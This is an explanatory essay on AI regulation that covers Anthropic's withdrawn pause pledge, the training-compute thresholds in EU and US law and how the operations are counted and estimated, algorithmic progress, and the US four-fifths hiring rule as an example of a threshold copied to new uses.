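Anthropic justifies dropping the pledge by arguing that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic has kept some commitments that apply if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, and says it can still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

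The case against dropping the pledge is that a promise to pause matters most when keeping it would hurt the business. Competition was foreseeable when Anthropic made the pledge in 2023, and the company dropped it two weeks after saying that it was becoming hard to rule out having reached the research threshold. Less than nine months later, it announced that it had met the rewritten threshold. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic was trying to avoid a pause, and the old policy would have required one only if the company's safeguards were inadequate. But other developers and governments now have less reason to rely on a similar pledge, since the company that makes it can withdraw it as it nears the threshold.

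Whether dropping the pledge was wise depends largely on what a pause by one company would achieve, which better capability tests can't settle. Anthropic's argument is strong if competitors would take its place, but if a costly pause would persuade governments to act or competitors to follow, the original promise was worth more than the flexibility that replaced it.

Outsiders can more easily trust a revised threshold if the people revising it don't know whom the change will help. Hong and colleagues lowered the success criterion for one laboratory task by a factor of five after their trial had ended, because the original didn't suit the equipment and materials they had provided. They made the change before learning which participants had used AI, so they couldn't have chosen it to favour either group. An AI company can't avoid knowing about its own progress, but it could commit to its tests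 and the consequences of failing them before training the next model.

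## Why do laws draw the line at 10^25 or 10^26 operations?

Lawmakers chose 10^25 and 10^26 operations because the largest training runs of 2023 were near those sizes. A few leading models had already passed the EU's threshold of 10^25, but no known model had reached the US government's threshold of 10^26. Neither number seems to come from a calculation of tolerable risk. Using training compute as the measure is easier to justify than either number, because a developer can calculate compute before there is a model to test.

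### Counting the operations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token in its training data, a typical model performs about two operations per parameter (an adjustable number, usually a weight) to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A model with 70 billion parameters therefore uses about 4.2 × 10^11 operations per token. It reaches 10^25 operations after about 24 trillion tokens and 10^26 after about 240 trillion.

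The formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of each text, but the error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 6% less than a detailed count, according to *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks but uses only a few of them for each token, so only the parameters used per token count toward training compute. Suppose such a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them per token and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 3.6 × 10^24 operations, well below the EU threshold of 10^25. Mistakenly counting all 600 billion parameters would give 5.4 × 10^25, well above the threshold.

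Developers can also calculate training operations from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. For example, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and running at 40% of that peak, would reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 290 days.

Deciding which operations to count is harder than adding them up. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include nearly all computing that adds to a model's capabilities, such as fine-tuning and generating private training data. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, the computing for all 100 counts. The guidelines exclude safety tests and failed experiments.

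Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main training run on a large body of data. The evidence linking compute to performance comes from that stage, and in 2024 later training usually added only about 1% to the compute used. Later training has since grown in some models, and Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about 20% of total compute for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. If a model used 9 × 10^24 operations in pre-training and later training made up the same 20% share, its total would be about 1.1 × 10^25. The model would exceed the EU threshold by the Commission's count, which includes later training, but not by Heim and Koessler's.

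The rules for merged models can make a bigger difference. If a developer merges ten models that each took 2 × 10^24 operations, the total under the Commission's guidelines appears to be 2 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, which puts the merged model at a fifth of the 10^25 threshold.

The Commission also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith might have used 1.04 × 10^25. This makes the threshold less exact than it looks for models close to it, though the error doesn't matter for a model at 5 × 10^25.

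### The thresholds and their duties

The table shows the main thresholds as of December 2026.

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Can a provider contest the result for one model? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | Over 10^23, and generates language, or images or video from text | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy, summarise the training data | Yes, the number is only indicative | Duties apply since August 2025 |
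| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Over 10^25 | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Yes, in exceptional cases | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU guidelines, modified models | Over one third of the original model's compute | The modifier takes on a provider's duties for the change, or the systemic-risk duties if the original model has them | Yes, the number is only indicative | Duties apply since August 2025 |
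| US executive order of 2023 | Over 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results | No procedure | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents; the largest developers also publish a safety framework | No procedure | Took effect in January 2026 |
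| New York's RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours | No procedure | Signed in December 2025, to take effect in January 2027 |

In California and New York, the heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a smaller company that crossed 10^26 operations would have fewer duties. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, also used a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

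The EU's threshold of 10^23 operations is a rough guide to whether a model is general-purpose. A system that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 operations, and a model trained with fewer than 10^23 can be general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks well. The Commission derived the number from eight widely used models with roughly one billion parameters, whose training took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations. It had first proposed a lower number, then raised it after dropping several academic and non-profit models from the examples, so the choice of examples helped determine the threshold.

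Under the one-third rule, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, the limit is 2 × 10^25. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25, about 3.3 × 10^24. The Commission made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute.

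One third of the original training compute seems too high a threshold for a rule meant to identify significant changes in capability or risk. Heim and Koessler cite 2023 research that found improvements after pre-training can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, though the fine-tuning usually takes little compute. A modification could therefore matter a great deal and still use far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and calls it primarily forward-looking.

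Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's duties by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

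### Contesting the presumption

A provider whose model crosses 10^25 operations can argue that the model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk category. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission says this level will rise over time. A company with a model at 2 × 10^25 operations could therefore submit test results, or forecasts if training hasn't finished, to show that the model is well behind the most advanced ones.

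The provider has to supply the evidence, and the duties apply while the Commission considers it. A model with dangerous abilities stays in the category even if its developer has added safeguards that make those abilities hard to misuse. This is sensible because the duties exist partly to check that the safeguards work. If the Commission accepts the provider's case, the extra duties end, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

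The Commission can also place a model below 10^25 in the category, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The EU can therefore correct both false alarms and misses, as long as the Commission has the staff to do so. The American laws have no equivalent procedure for individual models, so they depend more on the number being right.

### Where the numbers came from

EU negotiators created the systemic-risk category late in the drafting of the AI Act. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, whether to regulate developers of general-purpose models at all was one of the most contentious and heavily lobbied topics in the talks. The negotiators reached a political agreement on December 8, 2023.

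Commission officials then told journalists that they had chosen 10^25 to capture the current generation of leading models, and that it was only a starting point. But they also said lawmakers hadn't considered whether it would cover particular models such as GPT-4 or Gemini, TechCrunch reported in *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*. Choosing a number to capture the leading models seems to require some idea of which models it would cover. The officials may have meant only that lawmakers didn't debate individual products.

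In practice, the 10^25 threshold did separate the leading models from the rest. By July 2024, one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had an officially reported figure above 10^25 operations. Outside estimates also put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 above the threshold, and Heim and Koessler thought there might be a handful more.

No developer had officially reported training a model with more than 10^26 operations by then. The US order gives no reason for choosing 10^26, which was the default until the Secretary of Commerce set other technical conditions. Heim and Koessler infer that the order was aimed at future models, whose abilities would be the hardest to predict. They also infer that the EU wanted to cover the best existing models as well, because some already showed warning signs of dangerous capabilities.

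This is probably the best explanation for the tenfold difference, although it is an interpretation of the two texts rather than something officials said. The difference is also smaller than it sounds, because if the compute used for leading models grows fourfold a year, as it did when the rules were written, it grows tenfold in about 20 months. A US threshold that covered no models in 2023 would have started to cover leading ones fairly soon.

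The order's lower threshold for biology is less well supported. Heim and Koessler estimate that specialised biological tools need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, which is a reason for a lower threshold. But there is little research on whether more compute makes these tools more capable, and the quality of their data may matter much more. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for these tools.

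In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (March 2024), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated that a training run would cost about $10 million to reach 10^25 operations and $104 million to reach 10^26. He assumed H100 chips at $2 per chip-hour and added 50% for failures and bugs. Clark noted that many companies had already spent over $10 million on a training run but very few had spent $100 million, and he predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected.

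The European Commission has put the cost of a 10^25 run higher, at tens of millions of euros. Clark assumed that developers would use 8-bit numbers, which H100 chips process about twice as fast as the more common 16-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers and his other assumptions unchanged, a 10^25 run would cost about $21 million. The EU counts every operation the same regardless of precision, so a developer that switches to 8-bit numbers can reach the threshold for about half the money.

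### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler's case for using compute as a filter rests on a combination of features that other metrics lack.

Developers know early how many operations a model's training will take. Erben and colleagues think a developer can be confident of the number once it has committed its chips and settled its training plan, usually within two weeks of the start of training. Training typically takes two to six months, so a regulator can learn about a model months before anyone can test the finished version's capabilities or, after release, count its users.

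Training compute is also a single number, and because computing is expensive, developers already keep the records needed to calculate it. It is harder to manipulate than a test score. A developer can train a model to do badly on a particular test without making it much less useful, but using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model. Large training runs are expensive, so a high threshold leaves out universities and most small companies.

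Outsiders can check the operation count without seeing the model's weights or training data. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, and a regulator can compare an estimate based on that hardware use with one based on parameters and tokens. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods differ by at most a factor of two, even when researchers have to guess some of the inputs. That is accurate enough to expose a developer that reports 10^24 operations for a run of 10^25, but not to determine whether a run used 9 × 10^24 or 1.1 × 10^25. Finding undeclared runs is harder, and regulators may need new legal powers to get the cloud companies' records.

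The link between compute and risk is the most important feature and the most disputed. More compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring greater capabilities, and greater capabilities can do more harm. Each of these three steps is imperfect. If each had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with risk, the overall correlation would be only about 0.5 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself, which compute does not measure.

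For this reason, Heim and Koessler would leave the final choice of safeguards to later tests, and they argue that a metric this crude should trigger only duties that cost relatively little to meet. A developer might have to protect a model's weights from theft as a precaution, but should be able to relax that protection if the tests find little danger. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likewise treats a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Similarly, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess its risks under EU rules, whether or not anyone has shown that it is harmful.

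Heim and Koessler also say that stricter duties should come with higher thresholds, but the EU and the US did the opposite. The US order mostly asked for information about models above 10^26 operations, while the EU requires developers of models above 10^25 to evaluate them and reduce their risks. Heim and Koessler still find the EU's approach mostly acceptable, because providers can contest the presumption and the codes of practice can match safeguards to test results. That defence only works if the Commission is willing to accept good arguments from providers.

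The case for a filter doesn't determine where to set it, since 10^24 or 10^27 would be just as easy to calculate and check. The law firm Cravath (2026) urges lawmakers who want a clear numerical rule to consider whether the metric serves their aims and how it may affect the technology. The level needs the same scrutiny, and the right level depends partly on how many models a regulator can examine properly. Erben and colleagues suggest focusing on the 10 to 20 most advanced models and recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26.

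France and Germany also pushed for a threshold above 10^25, mainly to reduce the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and an internal note listed a review among its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). But in April it still hadn't committed to an update (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). EU lawmakers amended other parts of the AI Act in May, and the AI Act Service Desk's text of July 27, less than a week before enforcement began, still gives 10^25.

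## Do compute thresholds still pick out the models that matter?

Compute thresholds still cover most of the leading models, but they miss some capable models that were trained with little compute and include a growing number that are no longer close to the most capable. Since lawmakers set the EU's threshold at 10^25 operations, developers have learned to get the same capabilities from less compute, and the largest training runs have far exceeded the threshold.

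### How well compute predicts ability

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) relates training compute to scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. After allowing for developer and release date, ten times as much compute multiplied a model's odds of answering correctly by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%.

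Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the differences in performance. Even among models from the same developer and period, one at the 90th percentile of efficiency performed as well as one at the 10th percentile would have with 41 times as much compute. The more efficient model could therefore use about 2.4 × 10^23 operations to match the less efficient one trained with 10^25. With equal compute, the two might score 65% and 35%.

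Mertens and colleagues also report that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. The 32% describes variation across the whole sample, while the frontier figure comes from breaking down the score of the single best model in an early period (77% due to compute) and a late one (88%). The frontier figure is good evidence that nobody reached the top without a very large training run, but it provides little evidence about how many models come close with a small one.

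*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) helps to reconcile these results. It finds that pre-training compute predicts the upper end of the scores that models reach after further training, while models with similar compute differ widely below that level. This makes compute suitable as a filter, because a regulator mainly wants to know what a model might be able to do. But a fixed threshold also requires the upper end of scores for a given amount of compute to stay the same over time.

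### Algorithmic progress

The ceiling rises because better methods and data reduce the compute needed for a given ability, a trend usually called algorithmic progress. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that takes C operations today will take C / r^t after t years. If r is 3, an ability that takes 10^25 operations today will take about 1.1 × 10^24 in two years.

Estimates vary widely for how quickly the compute needed to reach a given performance falls. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, cites a study of 231 language models in which the compute needed halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into one scale of ability and found that the compute needed fell about sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of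 AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, including improvements in post-training. The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the model that has reached each level of ability with the least compute so far.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in needed compute | Time for an ability to drop from 10^25 to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| Study of 231 models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold (95% interval 1.8 to 6.3) | 2.3 years |
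| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold (80% interval 2 to 50) | 1 year |
| MIRI, median across ability levels | 16-fold | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted mean | 60-fold | 7 months |

The newest comparison also includes a rate of 3.22-fold a year (90% interval 1.54 to 6.75). That rate measures how fast the price of running open-weight models at a fixed score has fallen, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

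Epoch AI acknowledges that this evidence is weak. Tracking the model that needed the least compute to reach each performance level often means fitting a line to a few points, and has produced estimates of progress as implausible as 30,000-fold a year. Statistical models of the whole field use more data but tend to assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is false and could make an estimate several times too high. Developers can also tune models to do well on tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

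The rate may also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) retrained older and newer designs and found that the newer ones gained most in larger runs. An earlier estimate put a decade of progress at 22,000-fold, but for runs of 10^16 operations the gain may be only 20-fold. If this pattern holds, the compute needed for a given ability should fall more slowly as it gets smaller. The experiments were tiny, at no more than 10^18 operations, so applying their results to runs near the legal thresholds takes a lot of extrapolation.

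The most important factor for a regulator is how long a new ability requires more training compute than the threshold. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^27 operations. If the compute needed falls at Epoch AI's best-guess rate, other developers could reproduce the ability with 10^25 operations about two years later. If it falls threefold each year, that would take about four years. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would halve the regulator's warning time in both cases.

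*The Closing Window* (2026) cites yearly falls of 3 to 60-fold in the compute needed for a given ability. It argues that governments would have to keep lowering their thresholds and would eventually lose control of training altogether, because people could build dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters. A single H100 chip performs about 1.2 × 10^22 operations in a year. That would be enough to train an ability that needs 10^25 operations today after about six years if the compute needed fell threefold a year, and after less than three years if it fell tenfold.

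### How capable models end up below the threshold

Better training data probably explains much of the gain in efficiency. Epoch AI points out that DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so tenfold progress each year would imply a millionfold gain, which seems too much for design changes alone. Over the same period, developers moved from barely filtered web pages to carefully selected text, much of it generated by other models.

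Distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher", can save whoever trains the student even more compute. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance for about 3% of the compute. But the usual formula leaves out the compute that went into the teacher. The European Commission's rule does count the compute used to generate the training data, but this can be a small addition. If a teacher that uses 200 billion parameters per token writes a trillion tokens of training text, at two operations per parameter per token, that takes 4 × 10^23 operations. This adds only 4% of the EU threshold to the student's total, though the teacher itself may have taken 10^26 operations.

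Reinforcement learning after pre-training is another route. The developer rewards a model for reaching correct answers, and the model learns to reason at length before it replies. The best-known case began with DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about

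6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations,

or a third of the EU threshold. The company could have trained it on three times as much text and still stayed just below 10^25. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. If the later training made up 20% of the total, as in the estimate mentioned earlier, R1 took about 4.1 × 10^24 operations.

According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months, using less training compute. Since o1 was probably above 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act's threshold appears to have separated it from DeepSeek's R1, a model of similar ability. The Act's own standard for the systemic-risk category is whether a model matches the most advanced ones, so the threshold seems to have missed R1, although that doesn't mean R1 was dangerous.

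A specialised model can also fall below a threshold designed for general ones. ESM3, which designs proteins, took about 10^24 operations to train, roughly ten times the separate threshold for biological models in the rescinded US order. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that it could help with some stages of making a biological weapon and asks the Commission to use its power to designate models below 10^25. But the EU category covers only general-purpose models, and whether a protein model counts as one is debatable.

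Newer models are harder to place above or below the 10^25 threshold. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranked GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open-weight model at hacking, on par with the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. That lag doesn't show which side of the threshold the model is on, because a developer can catch up either by using more compute or by using it better. But if the threshold missed such a model, regulators could do little to correct the mistake, because they can't recall weights once a developer has published them.

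### Compute spent after training

A model can also improve when it does more computing for each answer, known as inference compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. If someone runs a 10^24 model with 10,000 times the usual inference compute, its effective size is

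10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8,

so it performs roughly like a model trained with 10^27 operations. The studies behind the rule support anything from 0.5 to 1, which puts the result between 10^26 and 10^28.

Many methods stop improving well before that. Ord notes that a GPT-4-level model might gain little from 100,000 times its usual compute unless researchers first found better ways to use it. The benefit also depends on the task and is greatest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

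The cost of heavy inference limits the kinds of harm it can be used for. Someone who could afford a million ordinary answers could afford only 100 at 10,000 times the price. That makes heavy inference impractical for flooding social media with propaganda, but still practical for finding one serious flaw in a bank's software.

*Beyond Training* (2026) reviews existing compute thresholds and finds that all of them apply to training and none creates a duty based on inference. Combining training and inference compute in one threshold wouldn't be simple. As Ord explains, a training threshold regulates a model, while a threshold that included inference would depend on how each customer used it, so the same weights could be below the threshold in the morning and above it in the afternoon. He tentatively suggests covering every model above 10^26 operations, plus any model above about 10^24 whose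 developer has trained it to benefit from long reasoning. This rule would have covered R1, but regulators would have to decide what kind of post-training qualifies.

### Estimates of compute

Counting the misses and false alarms requires knowing how much compute each model took, but developers often keep that secret. Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 publicly known models that it estimates took 10^25 operations or more. It names another 22 that probably fall below that level but might not. It rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision.

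When developers disclose too little about training compute, Epoch AI often estimates it from test scores. For models whose compute is known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the 10^25 threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below it. The method also assumes that compute and ability are correlated, so its results can't be used as evidence that they are.

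Regulators can demand actual compute figures from developers, but they mostly have to trust what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the three jurisdictions it reviews has an independent technical way to check reported compute or to find out whether a developer has left out a relevant training run.

### Ordinary models above the threshold

Some capable models fall below 10^25, and training above it keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023. By the 16-bit version of Clark's calculation, a 10^25 run cost about $21 million in early 2024. It would cost about $7 million now if rental prices had fallen at the same rate.

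Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed training compute thresholds. They project the total computing available for AI, estimate how much of it will go into training released models, and divide that among large and small runs in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. By the end of 2028, they expect between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP, with a median of 165, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26 FLOP, with a median of 81.

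Epoch AI's count of 33 agrees with the forecast's starting point of about 30 in April 2025, but it ends too early to test the forecast. A separate projection, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), puts the number of notable models above 10^26 at about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Its low and high scenarios for 2027 are 10 and 80, so even the near-term projection was very uncertain.

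These totals don't directly measure the EU's workload. They include models that developers may never offer in Europe and older ones that few people still use. They leave out models that other companies have modified so heavily that those companies take on duties of their own. Still, a regulator planning to study the 10 to 20 most advanced models closely, as Erben and colleagues suggest, would need another way to choose them from a list of 165.

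Kumar and Manning consider a threshold that moves with the largest training run. If it applied to every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute, it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028 (90% interval 6 to 35), which is steady enough that a regulator could plan its staffing around it.

The drawback of tying the threshold to the largest training run is that a dangerous ability doesn't become safer when somebody trains a bigger model. Suppose the largest run takes 10^26 operations, the threshold is a tenth of that, and training a model with a dangerous ability also takes 10^25. Suppose also that the largest run grows fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI gives for leading language models since 2020, while the compute needed for the ability falls threefold a year. After two years, the threshold will be 2.5 × 10^26 operations, about 225 times the 1.1 × 10^24 then needed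 for the ability.

A relative threshold also fails if models become more capable while the largest training run stays the same size, because the threshold doesn't change. Epoch AI describes something like this, with capabilities rising over the past year without much growth in training compute. A developer would also have to know the size of its competitors' largest run to tell whether its own model was covered.

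Raising or lowering the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and Heim and Koessler accept that the right direction isn't obvious. A rising threshold seems best for spotting abilities that no model has had before. But once an ability is known to be dangerous, regulators need to track it in models trained with less compute, and a compute threshold is badly suited to that.

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) shows why lowering the compute threshold may not work. Among more than 5,000 open models, the size needed to average 35% on six tests fell about tenfold in a year. (A smaller model doesn't necessarily take less compute to train, since one with a tenth of the parameters needs as many operations if it sees ten times as much text.) Puri also estimated the computing needed to run disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns with small models. Ten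 V100 chips, an older type available second-hand for thousands of dollars, would be enough for any of them. Ordinary work such as predicting protein structures or training recommendation systems needed more. These figures cover running models as well as training them, but a limit on computing low enough to stop these campaigns would also stop a lot of legitimate research.

### Would another filter do better?

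The most prominent critic of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere. In a 2024 essay, she questioned whether compute tracks risk and warned that thresholds could soon become obsolete. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) draws on that essay to argue that compute alone doesn't determine what a model can do, because data, design and later training also matter, and that the harm a model causes also depends on where people use it and what safeguards it has. Cohere contrasts compute thresholds with those for low birth weight, which doctors have clear evidence to link to harm.

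Cohere sells language models, so it has a commercial interest in which ones regulators examine, though it's hard to say which position that interest favors. A high compute threshold spares companies that train smaller models, while rules based on use or capability might not. Some of Cohere's evidence is also weaker than it looks. It notes that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 outperforms Falcon 180B, which has over 20 times as many parameters. But training the Llama model took 7.2 × 10^23 operations, which implies about 15 trillion tokens of text, so the difference in size exaggerates any difference in compute. Cohere also wrote that existing models were unlikely to meet current thresholds, when several had probably already passed the EU's.

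The main point of Hooker's essay holds despite these objections, and events since 2024 have strengthened it. Defenders of compute thresholds mostly don't dispute it. Heim and Koessler reply that the essay overlooks the threshold's role as a first filter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what regulators care about and what they can measure.

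Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* goes further and argues that a compute threshold only has to be a better filter than the alternatives. Testing every new model for dangerous abilities would be thorough, but it would waste effort on thousands of harmless models and burden startups far more than large companies. If reasoning models weaken the link between training compute and ability, lawmakers could also count the compute used for reinforcement learning or inference, or cover any model that performs as well as those above the threshold.

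This argument is persuasive only if the threshold catches most of the dangerous models. Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year, 10 of them dangerous, and a compute threshold flags 20. If those 20 include 8 of the dangerous ones, testing the remaining 980 would find the other 2, or one for every 490 evaluations. If the threshold caught only 3, testing the rest would find one dangerous model for every 140 evaluations, which starts to look worthwhile for a danger that could kill thousands of people.

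Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. R1 and ESM3 are plausible misses, but the evidence for them concerns general ability and possible uses in biology, not demonstrated danger. Whether a flagged model is a false alarm depends on what the threshold is for. According to Transformer's article, GPT-4 couldn't design biological weapons, so flagging it was a false alarm if the aim was to find models that could, but not if the aim was to make sure that somebody checked.

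False alarms are also easier to notice than misses. When a threshold flags a harmless model, the tests that follow reveal the mistake, but a dangerous model below the threshold may never get those tests. A regulator that examines only flagged models will therefore see false alarms accumulate and could easily conclude that the threshold is too low, even when misses are growing faster.

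## What happens when a threshold is copied to a new use or designed around?

People who copy a threshold to a new use tend to keep the number but drop the exceptions and follow-up checks that made it reasonable. A threshold can also stop reflecting the danger it was meant to limit when companies design products to stay inside it. US hiring guidelines and chip export limits are well-documented examples.

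### The four-fifths rule in hiring

In August 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against job discrimination, and four other agencies adopted common guidelines on how employers select staff. The guidelines included the four-fifths rule, which gave the agencies a quick way to decide which employers to look at. Under this rule, a group suffers "adverse impact" if its selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

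The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, the agencies' official questions and answers, gives the example of an employer that hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. Dividing each rate by the white rate gives 0.85 for Black applicants, 0.80 for Hispanic applicants and 0.75 for American Indian applicants. The rule flags only the American Indian rate, because 0.80 is not below four-fifths.

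If the rule flags an employer, the employer has to justify its selection procedure, for instance with evidence that a test predicts job performance. Otherwise, it usually doesn't have to. The EEOC calls the rule a "rule of thumb" for drawing an initial inference and says it doesn't settle whether anyone broke the law.

The legal text in the EEOC's *Information on impact* (2010) allows exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers, or if a recruiting drive brought in an unusual set of applicants.

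These exceptions matter because the ratio almost always passes when an employer accepts nearly everyone. Suppose an employer rejects anyone with an arrest record, which rules out 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of white ones. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so the ratio is 0.94, which passes the rule. But Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected, and the agencies would treat this as adverse impact. Even if the rejection rates were 23% and 4%, the ratio would still be 0.80.

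Small samples cause the opposite problem. In another of the agencies' examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) and 3 of 20 Black applicants (15%), for a ratio of 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the Black hiring rate would have been higher. The agencies wouldn't assume adverse impact from numbers like these, and they are right. Even if every applicant had the same 20% chance, a pool of this size would produce a ratio below 0.8 for one group or the other over 60% of the time. With 1,000 applicants in each group, that would happen only about 1% of the time.

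A test of statistical significance would prevent most of these false alarms, but the agencies had good reason not to rely on one, because small employers could discriminate heavily and almost never fail it. If an employer hires 25 of 50 men and 17 of 50 women, for example, the ratio is 0.68, yet the difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level.

### From rule of thumb to pass mark

Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace how this rule became a test for algorithms. Disparate impact is the US legal doctrine on practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group. In 2015, a group of computer scientists gave the same name to a formula, under which a dataset has disparate impact if

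(rate of good outcomes in the minority group) / (rate in the majority group) ≤ 0.8.

Even the formula's arithmetic differs from the rule's. The formula counts a ratio of exactly 0.8 as a failure, so it would flag the result for Hispanic applicants that the agencies clear in their own example. It also compares each minority with the majority rather than the most successful group. If an employer hires 50% of majority applicants and 70% of minority applicants, the agencies' ratio is 0.71 and the formula's is 1.4, so only the agencies' rule would flag a problem. The formula also handles only two groups. If most of the minority applicants in the agencies' example were Black, an analyst who merged the three minorities would get a ratio above 0.8 and miss the failing ratio for American Indians.

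Software then spread the 80% threshold. Watkins and colleagues surveyed seven fairness toolkits in February 2022 and found that six suggested it. Audit-AI described it as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC" and applied it outside employment. IBM's AI Fairness 360 used it in a tutorial on medical spending. Aequitas gave a model a "pass" if its ratio was between 0.8 and 1.25, and applied the same range to other metrics, including false positive rates.

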